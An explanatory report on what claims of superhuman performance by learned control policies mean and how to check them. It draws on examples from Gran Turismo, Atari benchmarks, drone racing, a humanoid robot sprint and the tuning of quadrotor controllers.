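# Superhuman performance claims in control tasks: what they mean and how to check them

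## What is being claimed when a learned policy is called superhuman?

Control engineering is the study of how to steer systems that change over time, such as a car on a track, a drone in flight or the temperature of a building. A controller is a rule that turns measurements of such a system into commands to it. Engineers traditionally designed this rule themselves, but researchers now often let a computer find it by trial and error, usually in simulation. The resulting controller, normally a neural network, is called a learned policy because its parameters come from training. Some researchers report that their learned policies outperform human experts, a result usually described as "superhuman".

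The claim that a learned policy is superhuman means different things depending on the task, who or what the opponent was, and how the two sides were scored.

### The loop, the simulator and the score

Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, writes the control problem as a single equation:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), e(t))

The state x(t) is the numbers that describe the system at time step t, such as a car's position, speed and heading. The command u(t) is what the controller sends, and the disturbance e(t) is a random push, such as a gust or a bump. The function f describes the physics. The controller picks u(t) after it sees the current state but before the disturbance arrives, so it cannot correct for the disturbance's effect until the next step. This repeated correction is called feedback.

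Real sensors rarely measure the state directly. A drone's camera, for example, produces images rather than position and speed. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann et al., 2025) describes two ways to control a system with such sensors. A separate estimator can reconstruct the state from a series of past measurements, or a neural network can map the raw measurements directly to commands.

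A simulator is a program that computes f. Most training happens in simulators because crashes there do no physical damage. But a simulator only approximates the real system, and a policy trained in it has adapted to the program's physics, including its errors.

Papers do not always distinguish the objective, which training or tuning optimises, from the evaluation metric, by which the claim is judged. A policy can do well on a badly chosen objective and very badly on the metric. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fuchs, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses lap time as its metric for a policy that drives in a commercial racing game. Lap time is difficult to train on because it arrives only once per lap and is hard to trace back to any one movement of the wheel. The policy was instead trained to maximise progress along the centre line of the track at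 each step, minus a penalty for touching a wall that grew with the square of the car's speed. Without the penalty, policies never braked and ground along the walls through sharp curves. With a penalty of fixed size, the policy either ignored it or braked to a standstill to avoid touching the walls.

Fuchs and colleagues used reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The current policy runs in the simulator while the computer records the states, commands and rewards. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to favour commands that led to more reward, and the cycle repeats with the new policy. In the racing project, each round consisted of 80 simulated cars driving for 100 seconds, and the researchers had no access to the game's equations of motion. Working without those equations is the practical difference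 from classical optimal control, which begins with mathematical models and objectives, whereas RL emphasises interaction and experience (Lee, 2026, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*). The two fields still share most of their mathematics.

### What the policy competes against

The baseline is the opponent a policy is compared against. It may be a person, from a first-time volunteer to a world champion, or, in racing games, a built-in opponent. The built-in opponent in Gran Turismo Sport follows a fixed path by simple rules and keeps a safety margin from the walls.

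The simplest controller that engineers commonly use is the PID controller, which computes its command from the current error, the sum of past errors and the error's rate of change. The engineer has to choose three numbers well but does not need a model of the system. A model-based feedback law takes more preparation because the engineer has to write equations for the system and derive from them, in advance, a formula that gives the command for any state.

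Model predictive control (MPC) does more of its computation while the controller is running. At every step, it uses a model to optimise a short sequence of future commands from the current state, applies the first and discards the rest. It then repeats the process from the state the system actually reaches. The number of steps it plans over is called the prediction horizon, and it accounts for everything beyond that only through an estimate called the terminal cost. Reiter and colleagues note that a good terminal cost permits a shorter horizon, and that longer horizons demand more computation, so the available hardware usually limits the horizon. A learned policy, by contrast, takes a lot of computation to train but little to run.

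Finally, engineers can optimise an entire trajectory offline, without a time limit, such as the fastest possible lap on a model of the car. This trajectory is a useful benchmark but not yet a controller, because once a car at the limit of its grip strays slightly from the line, the best line from there changes. Fuchs and colleagues say this is why the game's built-in driver follows such a cautious path.

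### Five claims under one word

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, calls "super-human performance" "a vague term" and lists what it could mean: better than the average person, than the average expert, than any human, or than all of humanity together. For control tasks a slightly different division is more useful, because engineered controllers are in the running too. A paper that reports superhuman control may mean that its policy is:

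- better than a typical person, say the median of some population of players or drivers. Where most of that population has hardly practised, this is a low bar.
- better than the best person tested. The strength of the claim then depends on who turned up.
- better than the best performance on record. This needs a large set of records, made under the same conditions as the policy's own run.
- better than an engineered controller, which could be anything from a PID controller tuned in an afternoon to an MPC controller that specialists refined for months.
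- near the best possible. No opponent can establish this. It takes a calculation of how well any controller could do.

The three human comparisons are ordered by difficulty, provided the conditions match, so a policy that beats the record also beats the median. Beating an engineered controller neither implies beating humans nor follows from it. In Gran Turismo Sport, the built-in driver was slower than 54 to 83 per cent of the human players, depending on car and track, so a policy could beat it and still be a mediocre driver by human standards. People are poor at some control tasks, especially those that require small, fast corrections without tiring, and a plain PID controller may already beat every human at such a task. A learned policy's win over humans there is not evidence that the task needs a neural network.

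A well-made engineered controller is arguably the real human baseline, since it is what people achieve when they have time, mathematics and computers, and it comes closest to Burden's last reading. That baseline seems right for deciding what to install in a factory. Whether the policy drives better than a human driver is a different question, and a paper should state which of the two it has answered.

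In 2025 MonoRace, a system from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, won an autonomous drone racing event in Abu Dhabi and also beat three human pilots who had been world champions. DeGeurin (2026) reported this under the headline *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*. The race supports a narrower claim, "better than the best people tested". Former world champions are strong opponents, but the race could not show whether they were the best pilots alive that year.

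Language research has had the same problem. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examines how researchers compute the human score on tests of language understanding and finds that people and programs often face different requirements on nominally the same task.

### What a complete claim names

A claim that others can check has seven parts. The table gives each part for the Abu Dhabi race, based on Zhang's (2026) article *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里* in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

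| Part of the claim | The MonoRace result |
|---|---|
| Task | Fly a racing drone through the gates of a course |
| Metric | The race result |
| Opponent | All the other autonomous teams, and three former human world champions |
| Information | One forward-facing camera, an inertial measurement unit (a motion sensor) and a model of the drone; no GPS or external tracking |
| Compute | A small neural network on the drone's own flight-control chip, issuing 500 commands a second |
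| Test conditions | Real flight, on a track and with drone hardware that the organisers designed |
| Margin | Not given |

Most of this evidence is unusually good. The organisers' hardware and track rule out a course designed around the policy, and the information row shows that the drone located itself without outside help. But the last row lacks a winning margin. Zhang gives a top speed of 100 kilometres an hour, but a drone can have the higher top speed and still lose, or win by only a hundredth of a second. Without the race times, we cannot tell whether a second race would have gone the same way.

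Whether a policy counts as superhuman depends as much on the test conditions as on the opponent. In 2021, the Gran Turismo project's policy beat the fastest human lap in a simulator. Maher (2026), in *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit*, described real autonomous race cars as still a few seconds off human pace. The claim "AI beats human racing drivers" is therefore true only in the simulator.

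The compute entry should list, for both the policy and the baseline, the processing used for training or tuning beforehand and the processing allowed for each decision during the run. Papers tend to report compute only for the policy.

### A system small enough to solve

For racing and flying nobody knows the best achievable score exactly, which makes it hard to see what a given margin is worth. It helps to have one system where the answer is known. Take a single number x, say a boat's distance from its intended line, which evolves as

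x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

where u is the steering correction and w is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, independent from step to step. The metric is the long-run average of x² + u², and lower is better. Being off the line costs something, and so does correcting, so cancelling every deviation at once is not obviously right.

This is a linear-quadratic problem, meaning that the state evolves linearly and the cost is quadratic. Recht argues that this is the simplest non-trivial class of problems in control, and *A homotopic approach to policy gradients for linear quadratic regulators* (2021) describes it as one of the few with a closed-form optimal controller.

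The derivation takes a few lines. Suppose that starting at x, rather than on the line, adds P·x² to the total future cost, for some number P still to be found. That extra cost must equal the cost of the present step plus the extra cost carried into the next one, with u chosen as well as possible:

P·x² = minimum over u of [ x² + u² + P·(x + u)² ]

The noise is missing from this equation because it adds the same amount, P times its variance, at every step whatever the controller does. It raises the bill without changing the best command. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −P/(1+P)·x. Putting that back into the equation and dividing by x² leaves

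P = 1 + P/(1+P)

which simplifies to P² − P − 1 = 0. The positive solution is P = (1+√5)/2, or about 1.618, the golden ratio. The best rule is therefore u = −0.618x: correct about 62 per cent of the deviation at each step. Since the noise has variance 1, the average cost per step is P itself, 1.618.

McCausland (1972), in *A Simple Optimal Control Sequence in Terms of Fibonacci Numbers*, derived the same number differently. He solved the system without noise, requiring it to end at zero, for one, two and three steps. The cost factors are 2, 5/3 and 13/8, which are ratios of neighbouring Fibonacci numbers, and they approach 1.618 as the number of steps grows.

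Rudolf Kalman proved in 1960 that no controller of any kind can average less than this, a theorem restated in *The Power of Linear Controllers in LQR Control* (Goel and Hassibi, 2020). It applies to neural networks as well as straight-line rules, provided the controller does not know the noise in advance. Goel and Hassibi also analyse a controller that does know it, which for this system could bring the average down to 1/√5, about 0.447. If a policy scored 1.2 here over a very long run, the sensible conclusion would be that information about future noise had leaked to it, or that the scoring was wrong.

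Suppose a learned policy has an average cost of 1.65. A rule that always corrects a fixed fraction k of the deviation has an average cost of (1 + k²)/(2k − k²). A person who cancels the whole deviation every time (k = 1) averages 2.00, so the policy beats them by a wide margin. The policy also narrowly beats an engineered controller with k = 0.5, which averages 1.667, but loses to one with k = 0.6, which has the same design and averages 1.619. The policy's optimality gap, the difference between its cost and the lowest cost any controller could reach, is 0.032, or about 2 per cent, regardless of which of these it is compared with.

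## Which humans were beaten, and on what terms?

Claims of superhuman performance first became common with games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home video console. In 2015 a team at the AI company DeepMind published DQN, an RL algorithm that learned to play dozens of these games from the screen image and the score. Joystick commands are cruder than those of a car or a drone, but the team's way of scoring programs against people became standard. Later work showed that it could set a very low standard for human performance.

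### The Atari yardstick

Atari games award points on very different scales. To compare results across games, the DQN team converted each raw score into a human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = 100% × (policy's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The random score is what a program earns by pressing buttons at random. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a professional games tester set the human score. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this baseline as the score of a person with two hours of play. By convention, a result above 100 per cent suggests superhuman ability, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) still defines the scale that way.

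The same percentage means different things in different games. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the 2015 reference scores, which remain in use. In Pong, random play scores −20.7 (0 per cent) and the tester 14.6 (100 per cent). The game ends at 21 points, so a perfect player reaches only 118 per cent. In Breakout the two reference scores are 1.7 and 30.5, so every 28.8 points adds 100 per cent, and a score of 400 is 1,383 per cent. An average over many games therefore depends heavily on the few where the range of possible scores is large and the tester did badly.

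Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, put human world records on the same scale. Across the 58 games with a registered record, the median record was about 4,400 per cent, which means its lead over random play was about 44 times the tester's. Rainbow, the leading Atari algorithm of the time, had a median of about 200 per cent.

The paper then introduced a second scale, with the world record at 100 per cent. On that scale, Rainbow's median score was 2.83 per cent, and it beat the record in three games. Rainbow-IQN, the paper's improved version, had a median of 3.13 per cent and beat the record in four.

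Time limits explain very little of the gap between programs and human record holders. The record holders played for hours, whereas researchers usually stopped a program after 5 or 30 minutes. In an easy game such as Atlantis, a trained policy never dies, so its score grows with the time allowed. But when Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit, Rainbow's median rose only from 2.61 to 2.83 per cent.

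Other terms had favoured the programs. The Atari emulator is deterministic, so the same commands always produce the same game, and a program can score well by memorising a sequence of them. When Toromanoff and colleagues made the emulator repeat the previous command at random a quarter of the time and removed some game-specific help, Rainbow's median score against the records, at 30 minutes of play, fell from 4.20 to 2.61 per cent.

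A later algorithm, Agent57, published in 2020, beat the tester in all 57 games of the standard set. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, calculated that its training amounted to 52.7 years of continuous play, longer than the games had existed. Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Learnable Behavior Control*, credited Agent57 with 18 world records and their own algorithm, LBC, with 24. LBC's mean human-normalised score was 10,077 per cent, about a hundred times the "human level", yet it failed to beat the best human in 33 of the 57 games. On the world-record scale, with each game capped at 200 per cent, LBC averaged 76.67 per cent, and *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* found no program above 80.

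The tester's score was a sensible baseline in 2015, when it was still unclear whether one algorithm could learn so many games. But it is weak evidence for a claim of "superhuman" performance, because the tester had only two hours of practice, and a serious player is still roughly a beginner at that point.

### The fastest of 52,000 drivers

Fuchs and colleagues' Gran Turismo project had a much better human baseline. Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, supplied the personal best lap of every entrant in three past online time trials, from absolute beginners to World Cup contenders. Within each trial, everyone drove the same car on the same tyres and course. Setting A used an Audi TT Cup on a track with a normal mix of curves and straights. Setting B used a slower Mazda Demio on the same track, and setting C used the Audi on a harder track with long straights and very tight turns. The researchers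 trained a separate policy for each setting.

| Lap times in seconds | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 75.913 | 99.408 | 126.701 |
| Fastest human | 76.062 | 99.445 | 127.319 |
| Policy's margin | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.618 |
| Median human | 82.300 | 107.259 | 133.980 |
| Built-in driver | 86.899 | 112.075 | 134.252 |
| Share of humans faster than the built-in driver | 82.6% | 80.4% | 53.9% |
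| Number of human players | 52,303 | 28,083 | 52,335 |

The policy beats the median player by six to eight seconds and the built-in driver by up to 13. It beats the fastest human by less than half a per cent of the lap time, and by 0.04 per cent in setting B. Both sides entered their best laps, so luck and selection also affect the result. Fuchs and colleagues point out that 0.15 seconds is a normal gap between top contenders in real and simulated championships.

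The result also applies to only one version of the game. An update in April 2020 changed how the Audi handled, so the old human times for settings A and C could no longer be compared with new laps. The researchers retrained the policy on a new version of setting A and compared it with 71,005 players who had driven under the new physics. It won again, by 74.686 seconds to 74.775.

Most of the policy's advantage seems to come from precision. Its path closely resembled the fastest human's, but it braked later and carried slightly more speed through the curves. An expert whose own laps ranked in the top 0.4 per cent told the researchers that a human could technically drive the same line, but would hit the wall in 999 attempts out of 1,000. The policy's lap times were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds over ten consecutive laps, compared with 480 milliseconds for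 a driver from the top 1 per cent.

Precision could come from better driving or better equipment, and Fuchs and colleagues tried to remove some of the difference in equipment. A program can jump from full left to full right instantly, while a person has to turn a physical wheel. The researchers measured how far a human could move a consumer steering wheel and pedals within one frame of the game (a sixtieth of a second), then limited the policy to 0.03 radians of steering and 80 per cent of the throttle or brake range per frame. At that rate, going from full left to full right takes about 0.6 seconds. The limit made no significant difference to lap times, so steering faster than a human can does not explain the result. The policy also had a small handicap, since it used automatic gears and experienced players mostly shift manually.

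The policy's sensors were harder to match to a human's. The policy received the car's velocity and acceleration, the distance to the track edge in 13 directions, and the curvature of the road up to 2.8 seconds ahead. The researchers chose only quantities that a person could perceive or work out, but the policy got exact numbers, while a person has to estimate them from a picture. When the researchers added random errors of up to 2 per cent, the policy still beat the fastest human in setting A, so the win does not depend on perfect data. With errors of up to 9 per cent it slowed down but stayed on the track. The experiment did not measure how badly human drivers misjudge the same quantities, so we can't tell whether the win depends on better data than a human has.

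The policy's skill was also very narrow. The researchers took the fastest policy from setting A and changed the conditions without retraining it:

- With the Mazda, it completed the track but overshot some sharp curves.
- With more tyre grip, it lost 0.1 seconds after brushing the inner edge in two curves. With less grip, it ran wide in the three sharpest.
- On the track from setting C, it got stuck in the hairpin and never finished.

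The comparison with human drivers supports a claim about three combinations of car and track, each with its own policy. We would expect a human who set a record on one circuit to be able to complete a lap of another, but we can't assume this of a policy.

### Are slow reactions part of the human?

The policy reacted in about 4 milliseconds, including communication with the console, while a human takes about 200. Fuchs and colleagues argue that this advantage is not unfair, because slow reactions are part of the human system rather than the challenge of autonomous racing.

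The argument seems right if the question is who laps faster, since a sprinter with slower reactions gets no head start. It is less convincing in two other respects. First, some of those 196 milliseconds come from the simulator, which gives the policy the car's state directly. A real driverless car has to take pictures, estimate its state from them and move a steering motor, and these delays are part of autonomous racing. Second, readers tend to take a lap record as evidence of skill in choosing lines and braking points, and a win that vanished at human reaction speed would be poor evidence of that skill.

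Fuchs and colleagues tested this by delaying the policy's responses in setting A:

| Added delay | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 ms | Still faster than the fastest human |
| 50 ms | 0.3 s slower than without delay, among the ten best humans |
| 100 ms | 1.4 s slower, with wall contact |
| 150 ms | More than 6 s slower, with frequent collisions |

With a delay of 150 milliseconds, still shorter than a human's, the policy performed at roughly the level of the median player. The test was unfair to the policy because it had trained without the delay, whereas human drivers have always driven with theirs. The researchers suggested that retraining might be enough to fix the problem.

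Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, ran the missing test of perception delay on GT Sophy, a later Sony system for the same game. They retrained it with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds on Lago Maggiore, the track where its lead over humans was smallest. All three versions set superhuman lap times.

The boat from the previous section shows why retraining can help so much. Suppose the controller sees the boat's position d steps late. It still knows its own commands, so it can predict where the boat is now and apply the usual rule to the prediction. The prediction misses only the last d random pushes, each with variance 1. The lowest possible average cost then becomes

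1.618 + d

A delay of one step raises it from 1.618 to 2.618. If the pushes have variance s instead of 1, multiply the whole expression by s. Without any pushes, the delay makes no difference in the long run.

A solo lap in a video game is highly predictable because the track never changes and there is no traffic, so a policy trained with a delay can learn to act early, as human racers do. The result on Lago Maggiore is good evidence that GT Sophy did not need fast reactions to beat people in time trials. It is much weaker evidence about racing in traffic, where other drivers cause random disturbances and where Wurman and colleagues report no test with a delay. We don't know whether retraining with a delay would have worked for the earlier policy of Fuchs and colleagues, though GT Sophy's result makes it more likely.

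### GT Sophy against champions

GT Sophy sent commands 10 times a second, while competitive players' wheels and pedals register movements 60 times a second. The researchers tried rates from 5 to 60 commands a second and found no substantial gain above 10, so GT Sophy's speed did not come from a high command rate.

GT Sophy received exact values for its own motion and for the load and slip angle of each tyre, which a human has to infer. A map of the track gave it 60 points along each edge and along the centre line, covering about the next six seconds of driving. It also knew the exact position, velocity and acceleration of nearby cars, including those behind it, which humans have to look for in a mirror. Humans had the advantage of seeing kerbs and the ground beyond the track edge, and of controlling the gears and the traction control. Wurman and colleagues list these differences and aim only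 for a contest that is "fair enough".

On 2 July 2021, three of the world's top players tried to beat GT Sophy's lap times, each on a different track. They could watch a "ghost", a replay of GT Sophy's lap, while they drove.

| Track | Human driver | Human's best (s) | GT Sophy (s) | Margin (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 | 106.417 | 1.547 |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 | 114.249 | 0.217 |
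| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 | 193.080 | 1.808 |

The margins at Seaside and Sarthe are far larger than those in the earlier project. The result was also repeatable. The researchers trained on Lago Maggiore from 15 seeds, and every run reached superhuman lap times, most within ten days and the slowest after 25 days.

After the event, Gallo studied GT Sophy's line, kept practising, and eventually lapped Lago Maggiore in 114.181 seconds, 0.068 faster than the time that had won the match. That lap fell within the range of GT Sophy's times over 100 laps, which averaged about the same as the best recorded human lap. On this track, then, the policy could routinely match a time that the best human had reached once, which is impressive but does not put its performance beyond human reach.

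The humans won the team race on the same day by 86 points to 70. Four GT Sophy cars competed against four of the best Japanese players in three races, with double points for the last. GT Sophy had the better lap times that day but still lost, because a race also involves passing, defending and avoiding penalties.

The researchers studied the races, enlarged the network and changed the training, the rewards and the mix of practice opponents. GT Sophy won the rematch on 21 October by 104 to 52. One of its cars collided with a human driver at the start of the last race, fell to last place and came back to win. GT Sophy was almost certainly stronger in those three races, but we don't know how the humans would have done if they too had been able to study the new version and prepare for it. GT Sophy's perfect view of the cars around it was also a bigger advantage in traffic than in a time trial.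 Wurman and colleagues say it never practised against opponents with blind spots and so did not deliberately exploit them, but it could still defend its position without having to look away from the road.

### What unequal terms do to a result

Whether these inequalities matter depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Exact sensor data are harmless if the product will have them too, as a computer opponent in a video game would, but they matter a great deal if the win is meant as evidence about real cars. The MonoRace drone had to find its way with one camera and a motion sensor, so its win is evidence of skill in perception as well as control.

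Reaction time and command rate are easier to deal with, because researchers can slow a policy down and retrain it. If it still wins, it didn't need the speed advantage. If it loses, the original win was real but came from speed of response, which is what buyers want in many industrial tasks.

The difference in practice between agents and humans is hard to correct. GT Sophy accumulated more than 45,000 hours of driving for a single car and track, equivalent to over five years without a break. Few humans would devote themselves to one combination that way, so the best recorded time reflects only the effort people have made so far. Gallo drove 0.285 seconds faster once there was a faster line to copy. A human record that has stood for decades while many people tried to beat it is probably close to the human limit, but a record from a single online event may not be.

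Differences in incentives are easy to overlook because the human and the policy appear to be playing the same game. Many Atari algorithms clip every reward to between −1 and 1 during training. Toromanoff and colleagues found that in Bowling this taught the policy to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time, since a big reward counted no more than a small one, while the humans were playing for points. GT Sophy had a similar problem when it was rewarded only for progress along the track. It could earn that reward by following a fast opponent without risking a pass, until the researchers added a reward for overtaking. Incentives also affect the human baseline. A crash in a game's time trial ruins only one lap, so people can take risks no one would accept in a real car, and their lap times may therefore be faster than they would be on a real track.

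### A faster sprint with no way to stop

In August 2026 a humanoid robot, Tiangong Ultra, ran 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds. Reports give different times because it did so three times in five days. *Exclusive-After outrunning Bolt, China's robot champion races towards real-world work* (Baptista, 2026) lists a preliminary run of 9.39 seconds, a semifinal of 8.86 and a final of 8.64. Reuters' *Robot Olympics ends with humanoid's 8.64-second 100m* (2026) confirms the time of the final. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026) agrees on the times but calls the 8.86-second race a repechage, a second-chance heat.

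The reports conflict more seriously about the previous year. AsiaOne's *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record at Beijing games* (2026) reports that Tiangong Ultra won in 21.50 seconds in 2025, whereas Global Times puts that year's best time at just over 12 seconds. This conflict makes the speed of progress uncertain but doesn't cast doubt on the win over Bolt's time.

The team brought three learned controllers for running, all trained in simulation, and used a different one in each race. Baptista reports that each continuously adjusted the robot's joints and balance without an operator directing the steps.

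Tiangong Ultra was much better at sprinting than at stopping. It weighs 75 kilograms and can exceed 17 metres per second. Even if it could slow down by 5 metres per second every second, it would need 29 metres to stop from that speed. The organisers provided a short run-off area and a crash mat, which the robots ran into. Tiangong Ultra lost its balance and crashed after the 9.39-second heat, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). After the 8.86-second run, it hit the padded barrier and fell with sparks flying from its waist, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026).

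Sprint time doesn't measure any of this. If the task were "run 100 metres and come to a halt on your feet", the record-breaker would have failed on those two runs, while practically every human sprinter would pass. Dennis Hong, a robotics professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told ABC News that the sprint was a significant milestone because balance, impacts and control all become harder with speed. But he considered whether robots can stop safely, notice obstacles and recover from mistakes a harder and more meaningful question. *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026) likewise reports that people who build robots regard sprinting as the easy part.

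In Gran Turismo, the human and the policy had the same car, so the margin came from the driver and the driver's information. In the sprint, Tiangong Ultra and Bolt had different bodies. Sport scientists quoted in AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026) say the robot did not win by running like Bolt or any other human. The engineers of its closest rival, a robot called Lightning, had lengthened Lightning's legs by 10 centimetres before the games, and it ran 9.47 seconds in the heat that Tiangong Ultra won. If short legs, like slow reactions, count as part of the human, the record stands. But comparing Tiangong Ultra with Bolt cannot show how much of the 0.94 seconds came from the controller and how much from the motors and legs. That would require running a different controller on the same robot.

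## Was the engineered baseline as good as it could have been?

In the boat example, how impressive the learned policy looks depends on one number in the baseline, k, which is the fraction of the deviation that the rule u = −kx corrects at each step. The long-run variance V of the deviation satisfies V = (1 − k)²·V + 1, so V = 1/(2k − k²). The rule's average cost is V + k²·V, which equals (1 + k²)/(2k − k²).

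The learned policy averages 1.65 in every row of this table, and only its opponent changes.

| Baseline's gain k | Baseline's average cost | Learned policy compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.32 | 69% better |
| 0.3 | 2.14 | 23% better |
| 1 | 2.00 | 18% better |
| 0.618 (the best possible) | 1.618 | 2% worse |

A researcher could call any of these opponents "a proportional controller" and report the percentage beside it truthfully.

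Finding a good gain is easy here. Every k between 0.52 and 0.72 beats the policy, so an engineer who tried 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 would find two, 0.6 and 0.7. Real controllers are harder to tune because they have several gains that affect one another, and usually no formula gives the cost. A reader often can't tell which row of the table a published comparison belongs to.

### A drone controller with eight gains

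By 2025, most researchers accepted that learned policies flew quadrotors (drones with four rotors) better than controllers derived from equations. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) asked how much of that advantage came from how researchers had set up the comparisons. In their main task, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a target along smooth looping curves, starting up to half a metre off on each axis and facing a random direction.

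Their engineered baseline was a geometric controller. A quadrotor can push only along the axis of its rotors, so it has to tilt before it can move sideways, and the controller works in two stages to match. The outer stage computes the acceleration the drone needs:

needed acceleration = −Kp·(position error) − Kv·(velocity error) + gravity compensation + target's acceleration

It uses this to work out which way the drone should tilt. The inner stage applies a similar rule to the errors in orientation and rotation rate, and outputs a total thrust and three turning moments.

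The last term in the equation is called feedforward because it comes from the planned path, not from an error. Without it, the drone has to fall behind the target before it speeds up. The inner stage also has feedforward terms, for how fast the drone should rotate and how that rate should change.

The two stages have 12 gains in total, four for each of three axes. Kunapuli and colleagues used the same gains for roll and pitch, leaving eight to tune. The learned policy had 275,717 parameters, counting a second network that its RL algorithm, PPO, uses only during training.

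### What earlier comparisons gave each side

The paper identifies three advantages that researchers had often given to the learned policy and not to the geometric controller:

- **The objective.** RL optimises a numerical reward, whereas engineers often adjust gains by hand until the flight looks good enough, without optimising the quantity on which the paper later compares the two.
- **The task's own trajectories.** A policy usually trains on the kind of flight it will face in the test. Engineers tend to tune gains while the drone hovers and then keep them for everything else.
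- **The upcoming path.** Many policies receive a list of future target points. Many geometric baselines lacked the feedforward terms, which carry the same information.

Kunapuli and colleagues surveyed 12 earlier papers, seven of which focused on learned policies. Three of the seven had no geometric baseline. The other four optimised the learned policy for a numerical objective but did not do the same for the geometric controller.

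The survey shows less imbalance in trajectories and path information, since three of those four projects withheld both from the learned policy as well. Only DATT, a learned tracking controller from 2023, had an advantage in tuning, trajectories and path information, and its baseline had untuned gains and incomplete feedforward. Unequal tuning was therefore more common in direct comparisons than the other two faults.

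To remove the differences, the researchers tuned the eight gains with Optuna, which uses the results of past trials to choose which settings to try next. The tuning maximised the same reward on the same curves as the RL training. Both controllers received the next ten points of the path. The researchers then took the advantages away one at a time, using a quadrotor with a rigid arm whose tip had to follow the target. The maximum reward is 15.

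| Controller (drone with arm) | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Geometric, with all three advantages | 13.79 |
| Geometric, tuned automatically but on hovering | 13.70 |
| Geometric, tuned by hand | 13.49 |
| Geometric, without the upcoming path | 11.94 |
| Geometric, with an integral term instead of the path | 11.52 |
| Learned policy, with all three advantages | 13.62 |
| Learned policy, without the upcoming path | 11.56 |

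With hand tuning, the geometric controller did 0.30 worse, which turned its 0.17 win over RL into a 0.13 loss. Hiding the path hurt both the controller and the RL policy far more. If the researchers had compared a policy that received the path with a geometric controller that did not, RL would have appeared to win by 1.68, about ten times the geometric controller's lead under equal conditions.

### The comparison on equal terms

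Kunapuli and colleagues gave both controllers all three advantages, then ran each one 1,000 times on the plain quadrotor and 1,000 times on the one with the arm. The errors below are root-mean-square values, which weight large errors more heavily. Yaw is the direction the drone faces.

| | Average reward | Position error (m) | Yaw error (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, learned policy | 14.20 | 0.119 | 0.274 |
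| Quadrotor, geometric | 13.45 | 0.158 | 0.483 |
| With arm, learned policy | 13.62 | 0.118 | 0.487 |
| With arm, geometric | 13.79 | 0.136 | 0.405 |

The paper concludes that geometric control outperforms RL on reward, but this is true only for the drone with the arm. On the plain quadrotor, the learned policy does better on all three measures. The researchers had expected the reverse, because the geometric controller steers the drone's centre of mass rather than the arm's tip.

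The two controllers also made different kinds of error, which the averages don't show. The learned policy removed the large initial error faster but then settled slightly off the target, while the geometric controller took longer but its error shrank to zero. Kunapuli and colleagues point out that the average error therefore depends on how long each trial lasts. A short trial is mostly recovery, where the learned policy is better, and a long one is mostly steady tracking, where the geometric controller is better, so someone could favor either controller by choosing the trial length.

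Some tasks consist only of the recovery. In one test, the drone with the arm had to catch thrown balls, and it had less time to get into position when a ball's flight was shorter.

| Time to catch the ball (s) | Learned policy | Geometric controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 65% caught | 30% caught |
| 1.09 | 100% | 37% |
| 1.53 | 100% | 49% |
| 1.99 | 99% | 97% |

RL clearly beat a carefully tuned baseline here. The policy received the position of the arm's tip, while the geometric controller received only that of the centre of mass, so the researchers also trained a policy on the centre of mass. That policy caught 72 to 94 per cent, so the missing information explains little of the gap except at the middle distances. The researchers suspect that the two-stage structure limits very agile flight. However, both controllers had been optimised for hovering, and gains tuned for catching might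 have been more aggressive.

RL also performed better when the drone differed from the model. The researchers varied mass, inertia and thrust by 20 per cent in the test, and the RL policy, trained without this variation, scored 13.35 against 12.01 for the geometric controller. Tuning the controller's gains on varied drones, a form of domain randomisation, raised its score only to 12.16. Adjusting eight gains cannot do much to correct for a wrong mass in the controller's equations, so giving both methods the same data does not help them equally.

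The ranking reversed when the simulated physics was wrong. Kunapuli and colleagues optimised both controllers on a simplified drone whose motors responded instantly and without limits, then tested them on one with motor lag and saturation. The learned policy's reward fell to 2.94, while the geometric controller scored 12.71. The policy had probably learned to switch its commands between extremes, which real motors can't follow. After training with motor lag and saturation, the policy scored 13.05, again ahead of the geometric controller.

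The paper's experiments were all done in simulation, and it does not rerun the earlier experiments it criticises. It shows that unequal conditions can produce a gap as large as those reported elsewhere, but not that they did so in any particular case. This report later describes direct tests of other published claims against stronger baselines.

### How a baseline becomes weak without bad faith

Tuning a real drone on fast manoeuvres risks crashing it, so engineers tune near hover and stop when the result is safe. Kunapuli and colleagues also found researchers who had taken their baseline from the firmware of a commercial drone. The manufacturer had chosen gains to make the drone fly acceptably for any customer, rather than to follow one set of curves as closely as possible.

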